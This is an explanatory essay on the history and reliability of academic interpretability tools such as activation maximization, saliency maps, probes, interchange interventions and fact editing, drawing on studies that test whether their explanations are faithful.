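# Academic interpretability tools before and beside mechanistic interpretability, and what became of them

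## What are these tools, and what would it mean for one to survive?

Interpretability is the effort to understand what a trained neural network has learned and why it produces its outputs. Engineers choose the network's architecture and training data, but nobody writes the rules it follows. Instead, an automatic procedure adjusts millions or billions of numbers until the outputs are good enough. In a 1950 passage that the computer scientist David Bau (2024) quotes in *A History of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Alan Turing expected the teacher of a learning machine to know very little about what went on inside it.

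From the mid-1980s, one way to keep models understandable was to use only those simple enough to read, such as decision trees. That became much less attractive in 2012, when the deep network AlexNet won the main image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Understanding such a network meant examining it after training. University groups had started doing this slightly before 2012, and by 2022 they had built tools to picture what a unit responds to, map which pixels matter, read information out of a network's activations, swap one activation for another, and rewrite a stored fact. After 2020, a research community formed around mechanistic interpretability, which tries to reverse-engineer a network's internal computations, and adopted several of these tools.

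### Networks, gradients and transformers

A neural network consists of layers of units. Each unit takes numbers from the previous layer, multiplies each one by a weight, adds up the products, and applies a simple rule to the sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. The result is the unit's activation, and the list of a layer's activations is a vector. Running an input through all the layers in order is called the forward pass.

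An image classifier takes a grid of pixel values and outputs one score per class, which a final step turns into probabilities. The network in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, by Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), was trained on 1.2 million photographs to score 1,000 classes. In most of its layers, which were convolutional, each unit took input from a small patch, and the network reused the same weights at every position in the picture.

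Training adds a sweep in the opposite direction, called the backward pass. The computer compares the output with the right answer, then works back from the last layer to the first, calculating for each weight how much the error would change if that weight changed slightly. These rates of change make up the gradient. Training then moves each weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error, and the process repeats.

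Interpretability researchers used the same backward pass with the weights frozen, to calculate the rate at which an output changes with each pixel or each activation in an intermediate layer. Simonyan and colleagues used it both to rank the pixels of a photograph by their influence on a class score and to alter a blank image step by step until its score for a chosen class was high.

A gradient describes only small changes around one input. Suppose a unit outputs 2a − b when that is positive and zero otherwise. At a = 3 and b = 1, the output is 5 and the gradient is (2, −1), so raising a by 0.01 raises the output by 0.02. At a = 0 and b = 1, the output and the gradient are both zero, although raising a to 1 would raise the output to 1. Several later methods were designed largely to address this limitation.

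A transformer, the architecture behind ChatGPT and Claude, works on text. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each token a vector. Every layer then adds something to that vector, and the running total at a token's position is the residual stream. Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions: for each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions it can read from and brings back a weighted mix of what it finds there. MLP layers work on each position separately, passing the vector through a much wider row of hidden units, the MLP neurons, and back down again. For token i and layer l,

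h(i, l) = h(i, l − 1) + a(i, l) + m(i, l)

where h is the residual stream, a the contribution of the attention heads and m that of the MLP layer. Since each step is an addition, the last vector equals the first one plus everything that the heads and MLP layers have written in between (leaving aside some rescaling). That makes it fairly easy to isolate one component's contribution and replace it. In models of the GPT family a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, and the final vector at the last position yields the prediction of the next token.

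Gradient methods require inputs that can change by small amounts, as a pixel's brightness can in an image classifier. A word such as "Tower" can't change that way, so on text these methods take the gradient with respect to a token's vector and then reduce it to a single score for the token.

### Five questions about one sentence

A language model given the words "The Eiffel Tower is in" continues with "Paris". Researchers have asked five questions about predictions like this, and each question has its own family of tools.

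Input attribution methods score each token by how much it mattered to the output, and one would expect "Eiffel" to score high and "The" low. The crudest method is to hide a word and measure how the probability of "Paris" changes. Zeiler and Fergus did the equivalent with photographs in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), sliding a grey square across the image and recording how far the class score fell. Simonyan and colleagues replaced those hundreds of runs with one backward pass and called the result a saliency map. Layer-wise relevance propagation, which Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) introduced in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, divides the output score backward through the layers until each pixel has a share. Two methods from the University of Washington, LIME and SHAP, need no gradient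 in their general form. As Bau (2024) explains in *Salience Maps*, LIME trains a simple linear model to imitate the network near one input, while SHAP uses a rule from game theory to credit each input with what it adds to every possible combination of the others. Davies and Khakzar (2024), in *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, recall that before large pre-trained models, "interpretation" and "explanation" mostly meant input attribution methods.

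Other researchers start from a unit inside the network and ask what it responds to. Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009), in *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, searched for the input of a given size that most activates a chosen unit, starting from random pixels and following the gradient upwards. They called this activation maximization. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, used a large collection of images with labelled objects, parts, textures and colours, and scored how well each unit's activity matched each label. For the Eiffel Tower sentence, the nearest equivalent is to pick one MLP neuron, collect the passages on which it is most active, and see whether they have anything in common. They might all concern Paris, or they might cover unrelated things such as Paris, cricket scores and closing brackets.

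A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a network's activations, without changing the network, to test whether a piece of information is present at some point in it. For example, they could run the model on the names of a few thousand landmarks, save the residual-stream vector at the last token of each name, and train a probe to predict the landmark's country from that vector. If the probe does well on landmarks outside its training set, the vector contains readable information about the country. Academic language researchers popularised the approach from about 2015, for properties such as parts of speech and sentence length. But a layer's activations may contain the country without the model ever using it. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022) objected to probes on these grounds in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, describing them as "dissociated from the network's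 behavior".

Finding out what the model uses requires intervening on it. A researcher can run the model on "The Colosseum is in", save one activation, and paste it into the run on the Eiffel Tower sentence. If the answer flips to "Rome", the pasted activation carried the city and the rest of the network used it. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks*, by Geiger, Lu and colleagues (2021), formally defines an intervention as fixing some variables at chosen values and leaving the equation for every other variable unchanged. Pasting an activation from one run into another is called an interchange intervention, which *Causal Abstraction* (2023) traces to work by Geiger and colleagues in 2020 and 2021. Meng and colleagues used a variant in which they scrambled the subject's name with noise until the model lost the answer, then restored clean activations to see which ones brought it back.

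The last question is whether anyone can change the fact. Meng and colleagues altered a small set of weights in GPT-J, a model with six billion parameters, so that it placed the Eiffel Tower in Rome. They then checked whether the edit generalised, so that a prompt about travelling to the tower from Berlin also led to Rome, and whether it was specific, so that the model still placed other tourist attractions where it had before.

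Having one of the five answers doesn't guarantee having the others. "Eiffel" may receive a high attribution score even though nobody knows how the network gets from the word to the city, and a probe may read "France" from a layer where swapping activations changes nothing. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) place the methods on a spectrum from correlational to causal. Attribution and probing help to find where relevant information sits, but a claim about how the network computes its answer also needs an intervention. A probe does become causal evidence, though, once researchers use the direction it has found to change the model's behaviour.

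The table lists the work from which each family spread, though that work was not always the first attempt. Simonyan and colleagues noted that Baehrens and colleagues had used a similar gradient technique in 2010, and Geoffrey Hinton found interpretable hidden units in small networks in 1986.

| Year | Place | Work | Tool | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009 | Montreal | Erhan and colleagues | Activation maximization | What does a unit respond to? |
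| 2013 | New York University | Zeiler and Fergus | Occlusion maps, projections of unit activity back to pixels | Which part of the input mattered? What does a unit respond to? |
| 2013 | Oxford | Simonyan and colleagues | Gradient saliency maps, synthesised class images | Which part of the input mattered? What does a class score respond to? |
| 2015 | Berlin | Bach and colleagues | Layer-wise relevance propagation | Which part of the input mattered? |
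| from about 2015 | Academic language processing | Several groups | Probing classifiers | What information is present? |
| 2016 | University of Washington | Ribeiro and colleagues | LIME | Which part of the input mattered? |
| 2017 | University of Washington | Lundberg and Lee | SHAP | Which part of the input mattered? |
| 2017 | MIT | Bau and colleagues | Network Dissection | What does a unit respond to? |
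| from 2020 | Stanford | Geiger and colleagues | Interchange interventions, causal abstraction | What does the model use? |
| 2022 | Bau group, Northeastern and MIT | Meng and colleagues | Causal tracing, fact editing | What does the model use? Can it be changed? |

### What counts as surviving

Each of these tools combines a procedure, a claim and a use, and one can fail while another survives. The procedure is the calculation, such as taking a gradient, which no experiment can refute. The claim is what people take the result to show, for instance that the bright pixels in a saliency map are the ones the network relied on. The use is the job people give the tool. Simonyan and colleagues used their saliency maps to locate objects in photographs, and anyone can score those locations against hand-drawn boxes without settling what the network relied on.

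A tool may stay in wide use after its main claim has failed, sometimes for good reasons. Barez and colleagues describe input attribution in much this way. They say it is widely used and helps with debugging and a first audit, but is not enough on its own to explain the internal computation. It is also a mistake to accept a claim because the procedure is sound. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists this among four ways interpretability findings go wrong. In its example, researchers use probes to show that a concept can be read from a network's activations, then report that the network computes the concept.

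The claim at stake is usually that an explanation is faithful. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) call an explanation faithful if it accurately reflects the reasoning process behind the model's prediction, and plausible if it convinces people. Most people will readily accept that a model answered "Paris" because of the word "Eiffel", since that is how they would have reached the answer themselves, but their agreement isn't evidence of how the model reached it. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation, and takes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning. An explanation that is plausible but unfaithful may be the worst kind in that situation.

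They conclude that a test of faithfulness should use neither human ratings nor the performance of people who use the explanations. They argue from an imagined system whose heat map highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users of this system would make better decisions because the nicer-looking maps go with the correct answers, even though the highlighted words have nothing to do with how the model decided.

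Testing faithfulness without human judges means assuming something about what reasoning is, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three such assumptions behind the existing tests:

- Two models that make the same predictions reason in the same way, so a method that explains them differently is unfaithful.
- A model that gives similar outputs for similar inputs got there by similar reasoning, so the explanations should be similar too.
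- Parts of the input contribute independently of one another, so deleting the words that a heat map marks as important should change the answer.

None of these assumptions is safe. Barez and colleagues point out that two networks can reach identical outputs by very different computations. A faithful method should then explain them differently. A failed test counts against a tool only as far as the assumption behind the test holds. Jacovi and Goldberg also expected every method to fail somewhere, because an explanation is an approximation and loses information. They called strictly faithful interpretation a "unicorn" and proposed asking how faithful a method is, for which models and tasks and on which inputs. Whether a tool has survived is therefore also a matter of degree.

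The null-model test is less demanding. Researchers run a tool on a network, or on labels, with nothing relevant to find, and check whether the tool still reports a finding. The test is nicknamed "dead salmon" after a 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis at the time found spots in the salmon's brain that appeared to predict the emotional content of the photographs, because it made many comparisons without correcting for chance.

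For a neural network, the usual equivalent is to replace the trained weights with random ones and repeat the analysis. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* demonstrates this on a small scale with a randomised copy of BERT, an early transformer language model, and 300 sentences from film reviews. Some summary measures of the activations correlated significantly (p < 0.05) with whether the review was positive, and a probe predicted the sentiment with nontrivial accuracy. A standard correction deals with chance correlations like these. The harder cases are results that comfortably beat chance but do no better than the same analysis on a random network. Probes are prone to this because a random network's activations still contain, in scrambled form, information about which words were in the text, and a classifier can learn that "awful" goes with bad reviews.

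Other tools have failed in ways similar to saliency maps and probes. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* collects examples for causal abstraction and for two newer tools popular in mechanistic interpretability: sparse autoencoders, which rewrite activations as a few active features from a large dictionary, and searches for circuits, the subsets of a network that carry out one behaviour. A tool that fails this way can still be useful, but its raw results are hard to interpret without a baseline. For example, if a trained network beats all 20 randomised networks, the p-value is 1/21, just under 0.05. The choice of baseline also matters, because shuffling the labels checks whether the probe could have learned anything from the data, while randomising only some of the layers helps to show where in the network a finding comes from.

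Passing a comparison with a random network is still a low bar, because a trained network often has several routes to the same output. Suppose two separate groups of attention heads can each carry "Paris" to the end of the sentence. Disabling either group alone leaves the answer unchanged, so an experimenter who tests them one at a time may conclude that neither matters. Another who looks for a sufficient mechanism can find either group and present it as the explanation. Both results would look nothing like those from a random network, so the comparison can't distinguish between them. More targeted interventions, such as disabling both groups at once, can sometimes do so.

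## What do synthesised images of a network's features show?

A synthesised image is an input constructed to produce a very high activation in a chosen unit. Anyone can check that it does by running the network on it. It is much harder to establish whether the image also shows what the unit responds to in ordinary photographs, and most of the later testing addressed this question.

### Climbing the gradient in image space

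The simplest way to learn what a unit responds to is to search a dataset for the images that activate it most. Erhan and colleagues saw two difficulties with this. It may be unclear what the top images have in common, and often only part of each image causes the activation. So they kept the network's weights θ fixed and searched over all possible images instead:

x* = argmax h(θ, x), subject to ‖x‖ = ρ

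Here h is the unit's activation, x is the list of pixel values, and ρ is a fixed overall magnitude for that list. Without this constraint, the search could often raise the activation just by making every pixel more extreme. The search starts from random pixels and climbs the gradient in small steps, rescaling the pixel values after each step to the average magnitude of the training examples. It stops when the activation no longer rises by much.

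They tried it on two kinds of network, trained on handwritten digits and on 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images. For each unit they ran the search from nine random starting points. Most runs ended at roughly the same pattern, which surprised them because nothing guarantees that such a search has a single best answer. Some third-layer units trained on digits produced shapes that looked like digits. But with 20 × 20 pixel patches the search no longer settled on one pattern, and they suspected that it had done so before only because the data were so simple.

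Simonyan and colleagues applied the method to a classifier of full-size photographs. For a class c they looked for the image I that maximises

S_c(I) − λ‖I‖²

where S_c is the score for the class and λ sets the penalty for large pixel values. They used the raw score, before the softmax step that turns scores into probabilities, because an image can get a high probability for one class by lowering the scores of the others. Suppose there are only two classes, dog and cat, and both have a score of 2. The probability of "dog" is 50%. If the search pushes the cat score down to −3, the probability of "dog" rises to 99.3%, although the image contains no more evidence of a dog than before. They also tried maximising the probability, and the resulting pictures were less clear.

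The class images often combined several aspects of an object's appearance in one picture. They had recognisable fragments, such as dog faces and fox ears, scattered across them, but did not look like photographs.

### Tracing one activation back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus started from real photographs. Their deconvolutional network, described in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, runs a trained network's operations roughly in reverse, to show which pattern in a given photograph produced a given activation. After the forward pass they set every other activation in the same layer to zero, then went down one layer at a time in three steps:

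- Unpooling. On the way up, a pooling step keeps only the largest value in each small region. The deconvolutional network records where that value was, in what they called a switch. On the way down it puts the value back in that position and fills the rest of the region with zeros.
- Rectification. It replaces negative values with zero, as the original network does.
- Filtering. It applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally, which spreads each value back over the patch that had fed into it.

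Since the switches come from one photograph, the result looks like a faint piece of that photograph, with the parts that contributed most standing out. Zeiler and Fergus therefore showed the nine strongest activations for each feature map (the activations of one filter at every position in the image). For one map in the fifth layer, the nine original patches seemed to have nothing in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background. Simonyan and colleagues soon showed that the procedure is equivalent to computing a gradient, except in how it treats the rectifier, a difference that matters for saliency maps.

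They checked the projections independently with an occlusion test, sliding a grey square over the photograph. When the square covered the region that a projection had highlighted, the activity of the corresponding feature map fell sharply. The test also showed that the strongest feature does not always have the most effect on the classification. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to the lettering, but the class probability depended most on the wheel.

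The pictures also led to a better network. In AlexNet, the first layer's filters captured very coarse and very fine patterns with little in between, and the second layer's projections contained artefacts because the first layer moved across the image in large steps of four pixels. Zeiler and Fergus reduced the first layer's filters from 11 × 11 to 7 × 7 pixels and the step from four pixels to two. Their network's top five guesses missed the right answer for 16.5% of validation images, compared with 18.1% for their replication of AlexNet. Their network also had denser connections in its middle layers, so the new filters may not explain the whole gain. Still, this is one of the clearest cases of an interpretability tool helping engineers improve a model, and the projections didn't need to be complete explanations to be useful.

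### Reconstructing an image from its activations

Instead of choosing a unit, one can take all of a layer's activations for a photograph and look for other images that produce nearly the same ones. Mahendran and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding Deep Image Representations by Inverting Them*, did this by minimising

‖Φ(x) − Φ₀‖² / ‖Φ₀‖² + R(x)

where Φ₀ is the vector of activations from the original photograph, Φ(x) is the vector from the candidate image, and R(x) is a penalty on images that look unnatural. Any differences between the reconstructions show what the layer has discarded. Several layers retained photographically accurate information. Even from the 1,000 class scores at the end of the network, the method produced five visibly different images that were practically equivalent as far as the network was concerned.

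This method works from the activations alone, without the switches that the deconvolutional network takes from the photograph, but it brings in assumptions about what images look like. One penalty, total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels. In its ordinary form it left small spikes in the reconstruction. A version that penalised sharp changes more heavily removed the spikes but gave a washed-out picture, so part of what the viewer sees comes from the penalty.

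In *Inverting Visual Representations with Convolutional Networks*, Dosovitskiy and Brox (2015) trained a second network to reconstruct images from a classifier's features. It could recover an image's colours and rough contours even from the predicted class probabilities, which is surprising because the classifier was trained only to name the object. As with a successful probe, however, the rest of the network may not use that information.

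### Why the search produces noise

In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) showed that a network can give a high score to an image that people can't recognise. They mutated images at random and kept those that a classifier labelled most confidently. With a network trained on handwritten digits, fewer than 50 rounds were enough to produce static that the network classified as a digit with 99.99% confidence. With a network trained on photographs, static reached a median confidence of only about 22% after 20,000 rounds. A method of generating images that favours regular patterns raised the median to 88% after 5,000 rounds, although people still couldn't recognise the objects the network had labelled.

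They also repeated the Oxford gradient method with some changes, including maximising the probability, and obtained mostly unrecognisable images that the network classified with 99.99% confidence. Adding a regulariser, a penalty or constraint that favours more natural images, made the images easier to recognise and slightly lowered the network's confidence.

Their leading explanation was that a classifier only has to separate its classes from one another. It divides the space of all possible images into regions, and the region for "starfish" can extend far beyond anything that resembles a photograph of a starfish. Nothing keeps a search for the highest score near the photographs. The images still contained features that set a class apart, but not arranged into an object. The one for "starfish" had the orange of the animal and the blue of the sea, and the one for "baseball" had red stitching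 on white.

Later researchers mostly tried to keep the search closer to natural images. *Understanding Neural Networks Through Deep Visualization* (2015) combined several new regularisers and released the software. The regularisers listed in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization* (2016) include blurring the image, limiting its pixel values, penalising differences between neighbouring pixels, shifting the image slightly at each step, and matching patches of it to patches of real photographs. *Synthesizing the preferred inputs for neurons in neural networks* (2016) used a generator, a second network that had learned to produce realistic images. The search adjusts the generator's input instead of the pixels, and the results look almost real.

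*Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) arranged these methods on a scale from unconstrained search to picking images from the dataset. Unconstrained search yields noise. With dataset images, it can be hard to tell what activates a unit from what usually appears alongside it. Methods that use a strong learned prior, such as a generator, sit near the dataset end, and it can be unclear whether a detail in the picture came from the generator or from the network under study.

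Their article appeared in *Distill*, an online journal, and became the standard reference for the method. They traced part of the noise to pooling and to filters that move several pixels at a time, both of which create checkerboard patterns in the gradient. To reduce the noise, they mainly described the image by its spatial frequencies, scaled so that fine detail no longer dominated the search, and removed the correlations between colours. They also shifted, rotated and rescaled the image slightly at each of 2,560 steps, so that a pattern had to activate the feature even after small changes. They used these settings to make and publish pictures for every channel (another name for a feature map) of GoogLeNet, an image classifier also called InceptionV1.

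A single clear image can still mislead. One channel seemed to respond to the tops of dogs' heads, because its image showed eyes and downward curves. Olah and colleagues then generated several images at once, with an extra term that rewarded differences between them. Some had no eyes and one curved upwards, which suggested that the channel responded mainly to fur texture. The dataset images were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon with a similar texture and colour. Another channel responded to cats, foxes and cars, an early example of what researchers came to call a polysemantic neuron.

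Olah and colleagues claimed that optimising an image "separates the things causing behavior from things that merely correlate with the causes." Photographs from a dataset can't easily do this. If nearly every photograph of a dog's eye also includes the rest of its face, the photographs that most strongly activate an eye detector and a face detector may look the same.

### Can people predict a unit's response from the pictures?

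If the pictures explain a unit, they should help someone predict what it will do. Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1 in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (2020). For a given feature map, participants saw some images that activated it very strongly and others that activated it very weakly, then tried to pick which of two new photographs also activated it strongly. The reference images were either synthesised with Olah and colleagues' method or photographs from the dataset.

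The ten participants in the first experiment were right 82% of the time with synthetic images, against 50% for guessing. With photographs, which were meant only as a baseline, they were right 92% of the time and answered about 3.7 seconds faster. The gap was wider in the same condition of a second experiment, where 23 participants were right 72% of the time with synthetic images and 91% with photographs. Experts did no better than laypeople, and channels hand-picked for their clear pictures gave no significant advantage over random ones.

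Participants were tested on photographs, which may have given photographs an unfair advantage over synthetic images. Borowski and colleagues replied that people mainly want explanations of how networks behave on natural inputs. I find this convincing for the use they tested, but synthetic images might still be better for predicting behaviour on unusual inputs, which Olah and colleagues had named as a possible advantage. The task was also easy, because the two photographs came from opposite extremes of the unit's range.

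Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues tested the claim about causes more directly in *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021). They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a square patch covering a different place. One patch lowered the activation as much as possible and the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation, which should be easy for someone who knows what the unit responds to. The study had 323 crowdworkers, with 50 in each of five main conditions.

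| Reference images | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 60% |
| Synthetic | 67% (68% in the paper's abstract) |
| Photographs, blurred photographs, or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images | 66–67% |

All the reference images helped a little, but the synthetic ones had no significant advantage over the others. A simple rule, choosing the copy in which the main object was less hidden, scored 63% without any reference images. The two lead researchers did only slightly better on the test than the crowdworkers, so a lack of effort or expertise doesn't explain the low scores. However, the square patches could not isolate small or oddly shaped features, and results varied a lot between units. The synthetic images failed to provide the general advantage that Olah and colleagues had described, but the experiment doesn't rule out that they sometimes reveal a cause.

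### Networks built to mislead

Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, showed that someone with access to a network can change its visualizations almost at will. Suppose unit F responds to feathers and unit D to doughnuts. They added a small classifier, E, that outputs 1 for a natural image and 0 for a synthetic one, and connected the units in a way that amounts to

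B = max(0, D − kE)
C = max(0, F − k(1 − E))
A = B + C

where k is a very large number. On a photograph E is 1, so B is zero and A equals F. During visualization E is 0, so C is zero and A equals D. The new unit A therefore responds to feathers in photographs, while its synthesised picture shows a doughnut. The classifier's task is easy because the search starts from noise and never passes through anything like a photograph. When they did this to every unit in the last layer of InceptionV1, its accuracy fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They could even make the pictures show the Mona Lisa.

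A second method needed no classifier. Synthetic images usually produce much higher activations than photographs, so Geirhos and colleagues added units that stay inactive below that level. In one layer of another network, ResNet-50, this made the visualizations of all 512 units nearly identical without changing the network's accuracy. A company could therefore deceive a regulator who relied on such pictures to audit its model.

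Few networks contain deliberate traps, so they also compared how an ordinary InceptionV1 processes photographs and synthetic images of the same class. For each layer they measured how similar the activations were, on a scale where 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. Through roughly the first two-thirds of the network, the synthetic images scored near 0, meaning that a synthesised cat was about as similar to photographs of cats as to photographs of aeroplanes or pizzas. The similarity rose only in the last third.

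Geirhos and colleagues concluded that feature visualization does not explain how networks process natural images. Their result is strong evidence that networks process synthesised and natural images differently even when both get the same class score. It is weaker evidence about visualizations of intermediate units, because the test used only last-layer visualizations. The correlation across a whole layer also includes many units that may have little to do with the class, so the few relevant units could respond more similarly to the two kinds of image than the correlation suggests.

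They also proved a limit on what the method can guarantee. Suppose a unit's activation ranges from 0 to 1, and someone knows which images produce the two extremes. Guessing 0.5 for every other image will never be wrong by more than 0.5. For neural networks in general, no rule based on those two images and their activations can guarantee a smaller error, because another network could have the same extremes and behave differently everywhere else. This worst-case result doesn't measure how often the pictures mislead people about networks trained in the usual way, and the participants who scored 82% clearly got some information from the pictures.

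### What remains of the method

The developers of feature visualization never offered it as a complete explanation. Olah and colleagues wrote that by itself it "will never give a completely satisfactory understanding," and they checked their pictures against dataset examples. That is sensible, but in the patch experiment, combining synthetic images with photographs worked no better than photographs alone. Geirhos and colleagues warn that an attacker can also manipulate which natural examples are chosen. They still consider feature visualization useful for exploration, and recommend using it to form hypotheses and testing them by other means.

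Neuroscientists also use the method, since they often want to make a neuron respond strongly. An experimenter can synthesise an image with a model of the visual system, show it to an animal, and measure whether the neuron fires. The image can be useful for this even if it doesn't explain everything the neuron does.

The method is harder to apply to language models, which now get much of the attention in interpretability, because words can't change by small amounts as pixels can. But some research still looks at image networks. In October 2026, Nick Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* returned to InceptionV1, whose late layers had long seemed to contain arbitrary mixtures of concepts. Cammarata attributes much of the confusion to problems with the architecture, made worse by weak interpretability tools. The paper reports that nearly all the last-layer neurons become easy to interpret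 when the network is retrained with later architectural improvements. If that is right, some of the baffling pictures from the original network reflected a badly trained layer as well as the limits of the method.

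## How does a saliency map decide which pixels matter?

The original saliency map ranks pixels by how much the class score would change if each pixel changed slightly. Simonyan and colleagues arrived at it by starting from a much simpler classifier, whose score for class c is a weighted sum of the pixel values:

S_c(I) = w_c · I + b_c

Here I is the image written as a list of numbers, w_c is a list of weights of the same length, and b_c is a constant. A pixel with a weight of 5 or −5 matters more than one with a weight of 0.1, so we can rank the pixels by the absolute values of their weights.

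A deep network has no such list, because the effect of one pixel depends on the others. Close to a given photograph I₀, though, its score behaves almost like a weighted sum. The first-order Taylor expansion, which replaces a curve with its tangent at one point, gives

S_c(I) ≈ w · I + b, where w = ∂S_c/∂I at I₀

The weights w are the gradient, so one backward pass computes them all. Each pixel in a colour photograph has a red, a green and a blue value, so it has three gradients. Simonyan and colleagues used the largest absolute value of the three, so gradients of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 give the pixel a saliency of 0.7. Without the signs, the map doesn't show whether brightening the pixel would raise or lower the score.

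Baehrens, Schroeter and colleagues (2009), in *How to Explain Individual Classification Decisions*, had already used the gradient of a class probability to explain a classifier that predicted whether a chemical compound causes mutations, using counts of 142 molecular substructures. When they ranked the substructures by average gradient, nine of the ten already known to cause mutations came near the top, and the five known to counteract them came near the bottom, with a mean rank of 138. They also noted that the gradient can be zero where a classifier is most confident and can mislead near an outlier in the training data. For outliers, they suggested averaging gradients over a small region around the input.

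### The localisation test

Simonyan and colleagues tested their maps on the localisation task of the 2013 ImageNet challenge. Entrants had to name the object in a photograph and draw a box around it, with five guesses per photograph. Their network had learned only from class names, so the boxes had to come from the maps. Since a map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object, they used it as the starting point for a segmentation. They sampled the object's colours from the 5% of pixels with the highest saliency, and the background's colours from the 30% with the lowest. A standard program, GraphCut, then used these colours to divide the whole picture into object and background, and they drew the box around the largest connected piece of the object region.

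This method had an error rate of 46.4%. The winner, *OverFeat* (2013), trained a network to predict boxes and reached 29.9%. The Oxford group's 2012 entry, a fully supervised system built on older techniques, had an error rate of 50.0% on the same dataset.

Beating a supervised system without training on any boxes is impressive, but the comparison doesn't measure the maps alone, because a wrong class also counts as an error and the group had switched to a deep network in the meantime. All five of the 2013 network's guesses missed the right class on 17.7% of validation images, which suggests that its box was good enough for roughly two-thirds of the objects it recognised. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (2014) reports that the group went back to supervised boxes in 2014 and won with an error of 25.3%.

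The task tests whether a map finds objects, not whether it explains the classifier. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a cabbage butterfly on a leaf, where the leaf may help the network recognise the butterfly. A map that marked the leaf could correctly show what the network used and still produce a bad bounding box. A map that outlined whatever object was in the photograph would do well even if the network had relied on something else.

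### Three ways back through a rectifier

Guided backpropagation and the deconvolutional network of Zeiler and Fergus are alternatives to the plain gradient that differ from it mainly at the rectifier, the step that replaces negative values with zero. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg, Dosovitskiy and colleagues, 2014) introduced guided backpropagation. Let z be the rectifier's input on the forward pass, and R the signal that reaches it from the layer above on the backward pass.

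- The plain gradient passes R on if z is positive. A unit that was switched off can't affect the score through a small change.
- The deconvolutional network ignores z and passes R on if R itself is positive.
- Guided backpropagation passes R on only if both are positive.

Suppose one pixel feeds four units, each through a weight of 1. The pixel's value on the map is the sum of the signals that the four units' rectifiers pass back to it.

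| Unit | z | R | Plain gradient | Deconvolutional network | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 1 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| C | −1 | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| D | −3 | −2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Pixel | | | −2 | 7 | 3 |

Only the plain gradient correctly shows that brightening this pixel slightly would lower the score. The other two rules give the pixel a positive value because they discard the signal through unit B, which outweighs the one through unit A.

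Springenberg and colleagues adopted their rule because their network had no pooling layers. The deconvolutional network relies on positions recorded during pooling, and without them it produced no recognisable structure for higher layers. Blocking negative signals, which come from units that reduce the activation under study, gave much sharper pictures. However, as Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) point out in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, neither modified rule can identify evidence against a class.

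### Multiplying by the input

Someone who asks which pixels mattered may want to know how much each pixel contributed to the score, rather than how the score would respond to a small change. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, illustrate the difference with two investments whose value after ten years is

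C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

The gradients, 1.05 and 10, are the right numbers to use when deciding where to put the next dollar. But if someone has put $100,000 into the first investment and $1,000 into the second, the first accounts for $105,000 of the final capital and the second for $10,000. Multiplying each gradient by its input gives these contributions.

For a deep network, the product of the gradient and the input is only a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the input were set to zero (Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues, 2016). *Not Just A Black Box*, the paper that describes it this way, also shows that the basic rule of layer-wise relevance propagation reduces to the same calculation in networks with rectifiers.

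The resulting maps look sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the image itself. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) point out in *SmoothGrad* that a black-and-white edge in the image can produce an edge in the map even if the gradients have none. And if black is stored as zero, black pixels always score zero, so a map for a black ball on a white background can never highlight the ball.

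Multiplying the gradient by the input also doesn't help when the gradient is zero. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network to detect DNA sequences containing both of two short patterns. In their published example, gradient times input missed one of the patterns, GATA. Their method, DeepLIFT, found both by comparing each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input.

### Integrated gradients

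Sundararajan and colleagues dealt with zero gradients by averaging the gradient along a path. The path starts at a baseline x′, an input that stands for the absence of any signal, and runs in a straight line to the actual input x. For input i,

IG_i(x) = (x_i − x′_i) × ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂x_i dα

where F is the network's output and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. For a photograph with a black baseline, this amounts to fading the picture in from black and averaging each pixel's gradient along the way.

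Their example of the problem is a network with one input:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

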